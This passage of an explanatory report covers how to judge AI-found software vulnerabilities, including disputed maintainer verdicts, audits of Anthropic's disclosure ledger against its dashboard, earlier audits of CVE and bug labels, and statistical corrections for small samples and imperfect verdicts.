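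An evaluator who had scored the vendor's first answer as final would have recorded a false alarm for a flaw that now has a CVE. The minutes don't record what changed or whether the vendor came to agree. Some board members said it can be hard to decide whether an issue is a vulnerability, especially when the guidance doesn't clearly cover the case. The CVE shows that the vendor's refusal wasn't final, but technical details would be needed to show that the vendor was wrong, and an attack that used the flaw would be stronger evidence than those details.

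### An AI finding that two projects treated differently

In March 2026 the security company Calif (2026) used Claude to look for flaws in text editors that could let a file run an attacker's code when opened. Its researchers told Claude they had heard that such flaws existed. Claude found one in Vim on 28 March, Calif reported it the next day, and Vim's maintainers released a fix on 30 March.

Claude also found a way to run code when someone opened a file in another editor, GNU Emacs. The attack uses git, the version-control program that Emacs works with. According to Calif, Emacs's maintainers declined to address the problem and attributed it to git.

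Calif published an archive that anyone can use to test the claim. The tester unpacks it, opens a text file in Emacs and checks whether a new file has appeared elsewhere on the machine. If it has, opening the text file ran code. The tester can also run ordinary git commands in the same folder without Emacs. If those commands run the attacker's code too, the maintainers' argument about git has some merit.

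That result still wouldn't settle whether Emacs has a vulnerability. Someone who types a git command has chosen to use git in that folder, while someone who opens a text file may not know that Emacs calls git. Emacs's maintainers could reasonably argue that git should be safe to call, and Calif that an editor shouldn't call it on a stranger's files without asking. If the test succeeds, an evaluator can report that the code runs and that the project declined to treat it as its own problem, but it would be wrong to call the finding either a false alarm or a confirmed Emacs vulnerability.

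### curl's public assessments

In October 2026, curl introduced public issues for minor flaws, where outsiders can also dispute its decisions. Stenberg invites anyone to comment before the maintainers decide. Anyone can object afterwards to a rejection or a severity rating, and the maintainers may reassess the issue if the argument is reasonable and convincing.

People who use curl can now say whether a real application does what the report describes. This is especially useful for AI reports that depend on unusual combinations of options. An evaluator can also see the reasons for a verdict and any objections, with their dates. In a private process, a changed verdict may leave no public trace until the project publishes the report.

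The public can also check the fixes. When curl announces a set of CVEs, researchers immediately use AI tools to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the fixes. Stenberg hopes they will now do this before the release, while the maintainers can still correct the release. Draft advisories are public too, so readers can point out errors in the list of affected versions.

The maintainers still decide which arguments are convincing, so this isn't an independent appeal. The people who comment may not be typical users, since an AI company whose score depends on a label has more reason to argue about it than a programmer whose application is unaffected. Evaluators should judge an objection by its evidence and ignore how many people support it.

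The main drawback is early exposure. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit flaws before users can install a fix. curl normally makes a release every eight weeks, so a flaw reported just after one release could be public for almost two months before the next. Some of this exposure already existed, because curl merged fixes for less serious flaws into its public code as soon as they were ready. Attackers could study those fixes before, but now they also get an explanation, often with a reproducer, from the day of the report.

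curl limits the damage by keeping high and critical vulnerabilities private. Somebody could still file a serious flaw in public by mistake. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem, and over 90 per cent of the reports in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity. But one mistake about a flaw like September's use-after-free would matter more than many correct decisions about trivial ones.

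### Reporting two verdicts

An evaluator can score a disputed rejection by separating the facts from the project's policy:

1. Quote the maintainers' reason and divide it into factual claims and judgements. "This needs administrator access, and we trust administrators" contains one of each.
2. Ask somebody who works for neither the operator nor the project to test the factual claims on the version in the report.
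3. Record the policy in the project's own words, with its date. Note whether the project wrote it before the report arrived and whether it treated similar reports the same way.
4. Report both results. If somebody has appealed, add the decision and who made it.

Checking for similar reports is practical at curl, where the maintainers often consult recent verdicts when they choose a severity. If a project rejects one flaw and confirms a nearly identical one, its policy may be unclear, or the reports may differ in a way the evaluator has missed. It is worth asking the maintainers which explanation is right before accusing them of inconsistency.

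The result for the file server might read: "The crash occurs on the current release. The project regards it as an ordinary bug because only administrators should edit the settings file." The hosting company's objection can appear alongside this because it describes a real danger to the company's customers, but it doesn't change the project's decision.

If a test contradicts a factual claim behind a rejection, the evaluator should send the result to the maintainers. They may have rejected the report only because they couldn't make the program crash, in which case nobody knows how they would judge a crash they could reproduce. The project's verdict is then unresolved until they answer.

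Suppose maintainers confirm 40 of an AI system's 100 reports and reject the other 60, and an independent tester then examines all the rejections.

| Result | Reports | Real defect? | Vulnerability under the project's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers confirmed it | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Maintainers rejected it under their policy, and the defect is real | 35 | Yes | No |
| Maintainers said it didn't occur, but the tester reproduced it | 5 | Yes | Unresolved |
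| Maintainers said it didn't occur, and the tester agreed | 20 | No | No |

Eighty per cent of the system's reports described a real defect. Between 40 and 45 per cent described vulnerabilities under the projects' policies, depending on how the maintainers judge the five reports that the tester reproduced. The tester's work has doubled the share of reports known to describe real defects without overruling any project's threat model.

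### Who chooses the judge

An AI company that dislikes a maintainer's verdict could choose who reviews its claim next. It could hire a tester who shares its view, or ask one CNA after another until one assigns a CVE number. The CVE Program recommends that CNAs ask whether a finder has already requested a number elsewhere and consider the earlier outcome, but it requires neither. When VulnCheck rejected some of its own records because the flaws were in an online service that the vendor had already protected, it told the researcher not to be deterred from trying MITRE.

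The operator can answer much of this objection by setting the terms before it sends the first report. It should name the tester, the software versions and the number of attempts allowed, and say which appeals will count. It should also promise to publish every result, including those that favour the maintainers. If the tester then upholds a rejection, the operator can't quietly switch to another tester.

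The tester should also examine a random sample of confirmed reports. Maintainers accept some reports by mistake, and if the tester reviews only rejections, corrections can only raise the system's score. Mixing the two groups and hiding the maintainers' verdicts would make it harder for the tester to favour either side.

Anthropic (2026) already does part of this. If an outside firm revises a severity rating already committed in Anthropic's ledger, the finding's page shows both versions, which makes it difficult to replace an inconvenient rating unnoticed. But Anthropic chose the firms, and committing to a rating in advance doesn't correct for a firm that was lenient from the start. An operator that wants to convince sceptical readers could let the projects approve the tester, or choose one at random from a list both sides have accepted.

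## Auditing a published count and calculating a rate

If an AI company announces 500 confirmed vulnerabilities, outsiders usually can't read its correspondence with the maintainers, but they can check how many appear in public records and whether those records support calling them confirmed. A rate calculated from the count also has to account for small samples, multiple findings from the same project, and maintainers' mistakes.

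### Checking a count against public records

An audit of "N confirmed" takes six steps:

1. Copy the claim word for word, with its date and the operator's definition of "confirmed", and save the page.
2. List every identifier the operator gives, such as CVE numbers, GHSA numbers, issue numbers and code changes.
3. Open each record. Note whether it is published, reserved, disputed or rejected, who assigned it and whom it credits.
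4. Open each fix. Check that it changes the reported code and that it came after the report.
5. Group the identifiers by flaw, so that each flaw has one row however many numbers it carries.
6. Compare the number of rows with N, and look for an explanation of any difference before calling it an error.

Some claims fail at step 2. *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, from the news broadcaster CNA, reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Unless those partners publish lists of their findings, an auditor has no records to check.

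Anthropic's own findings are easier to check. On 2 November, its dashboard counted 733 identifiers, but its public lists contained only 158 of them (95 CVE records and 63 GHSAs). The CVE records cover 91 findings and the GHSAs cover 62, with 55 findings on both lists, so an outsider could begin to check 91 + 62 − 55 = 98 findings. The 575 unlisted identifiers may also be valid, since Anthropic withholds an identifier until the finding's disclosure window has closed and the record is public.

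Matching records by CVE number is safer than matching them by the operator's own labels. In June, Anthropic's ledger listed a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. By November, it listed the same flaw, CVE-2026-26980, as ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. An auditor who compared the two lists by Anthropic's labels would have recorded one finding as removed and another as added.

### VulnCheck's audit of Anthropic's ledger

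VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity has publicly followed these steps more persistently than anyone else. His employer sells vulnerability data and advertises it at the end of his posts, so the company gains if readers distrust what others publish for free. This is a reason to redo his counts, which anyone can do, but not to ignore them.

*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard in June. The ledger listed 27 findings as fixed, while Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. It included a CVE number for only 14 findings, although Garrity believed all of them had one. CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had used to introduce its programme, was missing from the ledger.

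In September he repeated the comparison after Anthropic's first large update. The numbers still didn't match.

| | Dashboard | Main ledger | Separate public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed findings | 421 | 202 | None |
| CVE records | 462 identifiers of both kinds | 82 | 70 |
| GHSAs | (included above) | 77 | 49 |

Anthropic's withholding rule could explain why the dashboard's count of identifiers was higher than the ledger's, but it doesn't obviously explain why the ledger and the separate lists disagreed. Part of that disagreement may come from counting different units. If one advisory covers three findings, it adds three to a count of ledger entries but only one to a count of advisories. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to write the ledger and that too few people had reviewed it, but he offered no direct evidence for either.

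A delay in publication would explain most of the 219 fixes missing from the ledger, if Anthropic marks a finding as fixed only once it publishes the full technical details. Garrity had quoted Anthropic's policy of generally waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing those details. Projects had been patching about 3.4 findings a day over the summer, so roughly 150 fixes would have been inside that waiting period in late August.

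The 18 findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them don't meet the dashboard's definition of a patched finding. If all 18 were among the 202 fixed entries, only 184 of those entries could be part of the 421. But some of the dates may be wrong. According to Anthropic's glossary, the ledger still shows an incorrect patch date, marked as a correction, while the downloadable file puts it in a separate field called "corrected_patched_at". Anthropic has also switched its dates from Pacific Time to UTC, which moved some of them a day later. An auditor should use the downloadable file and, when the patch and report dates are within a day of each other, treat it as undecided which came first.

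### Withdrawn entries and the true-positive rate

Because the September ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were true positives.

The comparison only weakly supports that doubt. Fixes take time, so a new programme can have few of them even if all its findings are correct. An entry wasn't necessarily false if it was withdrawn because Anthropic had edited the details or because the issue was already known. However, the glossary also lists retraction as a reason for withdrawal, and it doesn't give the number of withdrawals for each reason.

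An auditor can still calculate how far withdrawals could lower the confirmation rate. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of 6,376 findings, and the ledger contained 419 withdrawn entries. If the firms had wrongly confirmed all 419, the correct rate would be (6,009 − 419) ÷ 6,376 = 87.7 per cent, compared with the published 94.2 per cent. Withdrawals could therefore lower the rate by at most 6.6 percentage points, but this limit doesn't account for mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

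Anthropic counts a duplicate as a true positive, which is fair for measuring how often Claude is right. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many distinct flaws the 6,009 confirmed findings represent. In the November ledger, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries (22.5 per cent) were duplicates.

The confirmation rate depends heavily on which findings are selected for review. By May the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8 per cent of those. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a caveat from Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security, that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random selection, so the rate may describe only the best candidates. The same caution applies to the 94.2 per cent figure, since the firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates by November.

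### What the November ledger changed

Some of the problems had been resolved by 2 November. CVE-2026-4747 was on the public list, and Anthropic had stopped counting its own duplicates as separate reports.

Infosecurity Magazine reports Garrity's count of the new ledger: 217 fixed entries, 4,866 that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The first two groups add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports.

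The two counts of fixes are further apart than before. The dashboard listed 629 patches, 208 more than in late August, while the ledger's fixed entries had risen by only 15. The 45-day wait can't explain the whole gap. All 421 patches counted in August were at least 68 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, so at least 204 patches that should have had a fixed entry by then did not. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, and some of the 421 may have turned out to be duplicates, but outsiders can't tell unless Anthropic publishes the reasons. For now, the ledger has an entry for almost every report Anthropic says it sent, but a fixed entry for only about a third of the patches.

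The press account of Garrity's audit contains small errors, which show why it is worth checking a critic's arithmetic as well as a company's. It describes 5,276 entries as "validated as real unique vulnerabilities", but that number is what remains after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals from 7,349, and it includes findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. The article also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5 per cent of all findings, when 217 ÷ 37,966 is 0.57 per cent. It mentions 1,668 new duplicates since September, but the ledger contained only 1,654 duplicates.

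### Earlier audits of the same kinds of evidence

Well before AI systems began sending reports in bulk, researchers had checked how reliable CVE numbers, bug labels and later code changes are as evidence. The three audits below don't cover AI findings, so their error rates may not apply to AI reports, but they show what goes wrong when people count labels without reading the records.

| Audit | What researchers had treated as proof | Sample | Held up | Did not hold up | Couldn't tell |
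|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schloegel and colleagues, 2024 | A CVE claimed in a paper | 339 CVEs | 43% | 11% invalid, 20% ignored | 26% |
| Herzig and colleagues, 2013 | The label "bug" on a fixed issue | Reports filed as bugs, among 7,401 fixed issues | 66.2% | 33.8% | Not a category |
| Kang and colleagues, 2022 | A warning that disappeared after later changes | 1,357 warnings | 49% | 13% | 38% |

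Schloegel and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, examined 150 fuzzing papers, 59 of which claimed at least one CVE. They picked 35 of those 59 at random and looked up all 339 CVEs claimed in them. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 145 (43 per cent). Another 88 were still marked as reserved, so the researchers couldn't see their descriptions. If every reserved CVE was valid, the share would rise to 69 per cent.

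The invalid group included duplicates, disputed records and reports that maintainers didn't consider bugs. Of the 69 that maintainers had ignored, 14 concerned projects that hardly anyone used or that developers had abandoned years earlier. One paper listed six CVE numbers for a single bug in the JavaScript engine mjs, and the engine's maintainers never acknowledged the bug. Another claimed seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines, but the developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

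The papers that claimed few CVEs did much better. In 18 of the 35 papers, developers had fixed every CVE, but those papers claimed only 67 of the 339 CVEs. The other 17 claimed 272, an average of 16 each, and only about 28 per cent were valid. Schloegel and colleagues blame the pressure on researchers to show real-world impact. An AI company under pressure to show a large number has the same temptation. Schloegel and colleagues recommend that, ideally, only maintainers should request CVEs, and that researchers who request one themselves should link to the bug report.

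In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked whether issues filed as bugs were really bugs, using 7,401 issues that five Java projects had closed as fixed. Herzig classified every issue by reading the report, the discussion and, where necessary, the code change. He then passed the 3,093 that he thought had the wrong label to Just, who reclassified them without seeing Herzig's answers, and the two settled their disagreements. A third of the issues filed as bugs had led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature, better documentation or tidier code. Among issues that the researchers could link to a code change, the share was still 29 per cent on average, so counting only those issues would have removed little of the error.

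These rates are probably too low, because nobody rechecked the issues whose labels Herzig had accepted. The team suspects that users call most problems bugs, that many trackers use "bug" as the default label, and that developers rarely correct the label after the work is done. An evaluator who counts fixed AI reports labeled "bug" could likewise include some that aren't bugs, and would still need to check whether the rest are vulnerabilities.

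Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, examined a shortcut that evaluators of AI findings might also take. The tool FindBugs matches Java code against patterns of common mistakes. Researchers had assumed that a FindBugs warning was a real problem the developers had fixed if it disappeared from a later version of the code, and a false alarm if it remained.

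Two of the researchers independently examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared. They agreed closely, and judged that 49 per cent described something developers had acted on. In another 38 per cent, the code had changed so much that they couldn't tell why the warning had gone. For example, FindBugs flagged an inefficient way of creating a number in the code of Derby, a database. The developers later removed that line when they changed what that piece of code did.

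The share of warnings counted as correct also depended on the date of the later version. It was 40 per cent when the researchers compared the code with a version from two years later, and 54 per cent with one from four years later. In Derby, the share rose from 10 to 66 per cent. A warning may therefore be right even if developers haven't acted on it yet, or have been wrong even if it has disappeared. For the same reason, a reproducer that stops working doesn't prove that the maintainers meant to fix the flaw.

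### Confidence intervals for small samples

After checking the count, an evaluator may want to know how well it predicts the next batch. curl confirmed five of 45 scanner findings, or 11.1 per cent. That figure has no sampling error as a description of that batch, but if the scanner produced another 45 findings of the same kind, curl might well confirm three or eight.

A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate. The method for a 95 per cent interval produces a range that contains the underlying rate about 95 times in 100. The most familiar formula works badly for small samples: for one confirmation out of five, it gives a range from −15 to 55 per cent, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of findings and *z* is 1.96:

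- **Centre** = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- **Margin** = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 5 of 45, the centre is 14.2 per cent and the margin is 9.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 4.8 to 23.5 per cent.

| Findings on curl | Result | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner, vulnerabilities | 5 of 45 | 11% | 4.8–23.5% |
| OSS Scanner, real problems of any kind | 41 of 45 | 91% | 79.3–96.5% |
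| Mythos scan, vulnerabilities | 1 of 5 | 20% | 3.6–62.4% |
| Mythos scan, real problems of any kind | 2 of 5 | 40% | 11.8–76.9% |

One confirmation out of five can't show that Mythos was better than the scanner, or that four in five Mythos findings are wrong. The Mythos rate of 20 per cent is nearly twice the scanner's 11 per cent, but the scanner's whole interval fits inside the Mythos interval of 4 to 62 per cent. Garrity thought the ledger's results appeared to align with curl's experience of five findings becoming one, but many different results would align with an interval that wide.

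The count of two real problems out of five is slightly more informative. Its interval ends well below the outside firms' 94.2 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the firms hadn't selected or checked those five findings, which all came from one scan of one heavily tested program. The result is a reason to doubt that 94.2 per cent applies to unreviewed findings in curl, though it is little evidence about other projects.

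A confidence interval also can't correct for a biased sample. The Wilson interval for the firms' 6,009 out of 6,376 extends only about 0.6 percentage points either side of the rate. If the firms mostly saw the best candidates, the rate for all 37,966 could be far outside that interval.

### Why findings from one project are not independent

The Wilson formula assumes that verdicts are independent. Verdicts from one project usually aren't, because the same few people judge them under the same policy, and the AI system may repeat one misunderstanding throughout the code. If the file server's maintainers decide that they trust whoever writes the settings file, that decision settles every report about the file. In the Mythos scan, all three false positives described shortcomings that curl had already documented.

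The 45 findings may provide somewhat less evidence about curl than 45 independent findings would. They are a sample of only one project when used to support a claim about open-source software in general, and no formula can estimate from a single project how much projects differ.

With several projects, statisticians can estimate the loss. If each project receives *m* reports, the effective number of reports is:

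**Effective number** = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *r* measures how similar the verdicts within a project are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different projects, and 1 if each project gives all its reports the same verdict. Suppose an operator sends ten reports to each of ten projects, maintainers confirm 20 of the 100, and *r* is 0.3. The effective number of reports is 100 ÷ 3.7, or about 27, and the interval widens from 13–29 per cent to about 9–38 per cent. Sending the 100 reports to 100 projects would avoid this loss of precision, but the operator would have to learn 100 security policies.

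An evaluator who doesn't know *r* can recalculate the rate with each project left out in turn. If leaving out one project changes the rate sharply, the result depends too much on that project. This is a risk with Anthropic's findings, because three projects (wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice) account for 35 of the 98 that have public identifiers.

### Correcting for imperfect verdicts

Maintainers sometimes reject a real vulnerability or confirm something that isn't one. If an evaluator knows how often each happens, a short formula gives the share of reports that were actually right:

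**True share** = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

- *q* is the observed confirmation rate.
- *s* is the share of real vulnerabilities that maintainers confirm.
- *f* is the share of other reports that they also confirm.

The formula comes from adding up the two sources of confirmations. If *t* is the true share of reports that describe real vulnerabilities, those reports contribute *s* × *t* to the confirmation rate, and the other reports contribute *f* × (1 − *t*). So *q* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*), and solving for *t* gives the formula. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

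Suppose maintainers assess 200 reports and confirm 80, so *q* is 40 per cent. Assume, for illustration, that they confirm 80 per cent of real vulnerabilities and 10 per cent of everything else. The true share is then (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 43 per cent. This is close to the observed rate because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Maintainers miss about 17 real vulnerabilities and wrongly confirm about 11 other reports.

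Other assumptions give very different answers from the same 80 confirmations.

| | f = 2% | f = 10% | f = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s = 95%** | 41% | 35% | 21% |
| **s = 80%** | 49% | 43% | 27% |
| **s = 60%** | 66% | 60% | 43% |

The true share could be anywhere from 21 to 66 per cent, and none of these assumptions is absurd. Overworked maintainers may call borderline flaws ordinary bugs, which would lower *s*, while others may issue CVEs to avoid appeals, which would raise *f*. An operator could choose the values that make its system look better, so it should publish the whole table and the uncorrected rate.

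The correction also magnifies sampling error. The Wilson interval for 80 out of 200 runs from 33 to 47 per cent. Applying the formula to both ends, with *s* at 80 per cent and *f* at 10 per cent, gives 34 to 53 per cent. *f* matters most when the observed rate is low. For curl's 11.1 per cent, with *s* at 80 per cent, the true share is 14 per cent if maintainers never confirm a wrong report, and under 2 per cent if they confirm one in ten. If *f* were 12 per cent, the result would be negative, so the assumed values couldn't be right.

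The earlier audits mostly measure something other than *s* and *f*. Kang and colleagues measured what fraction of the warnings that had disappeared were right, whereas *s* is the fraction of right warnings that disappeared. These fractions can be very different.

Measuring the errors is better than assuming them. An independent panel can examine separate random samples of the confirmed and rejected reports. If it upholds 90 per cent of the confirmations and finds that 20 per cent of the rejected reports were real vulnerabilities, the true share is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48 per cent, with no need for *s* or *f*.

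Any such correction needs a definition of "real" that doesn't depend on the maintainers. If a vulnerability is whatever the project regards as one under its policy, the maintainers' considered verdict can be wrong only through slips such as testing the wrong version. The correction makes sense for a question like "could an attacker harm someone who runs this program in the usual way?", which a panel can answer differently from the maintainers. It covers only assessed reports, so the lowest and highest rates are still needed to account for unresolved ones.

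### The minimum to report

A reader can repeat most of these checks if the operator publishes nine facts. curl's verdicts on the scanner's findings include nearly all of them, but Anthropic's dashboard and ledger, which cover far more reports, omit several.

| Fact | OSS Scanner findings on curl | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 45 | 5,087 |
| Answered | 45 | 3,635 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5 | Not published |
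| Rejected as vulnerabilities | 40, of which 36 were ordinary bugs | Not published |
| Duplicates | None listed | 1,654 of its own, already left out of the reports sent; others not published |
| Unresolved | 0 | Not published |
| Date of the count | November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Projects | curl | 680, many not yet named |
| Who judged | curl's maintainers, in initial verdicts | Outside firms for 1,862 reports; maintainers' verdicts not published |

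Each report should be counted only once, as confirmed, rejected, duplicate or unresolved, and the four counts should add up to the number of reports sent. The sum should exclude the count of answered reports, because an answered report may still be unresolved. If the numbers don't add up, the operator has counted some reports twice or left some out, and a reader should ask which before calculating a rate.
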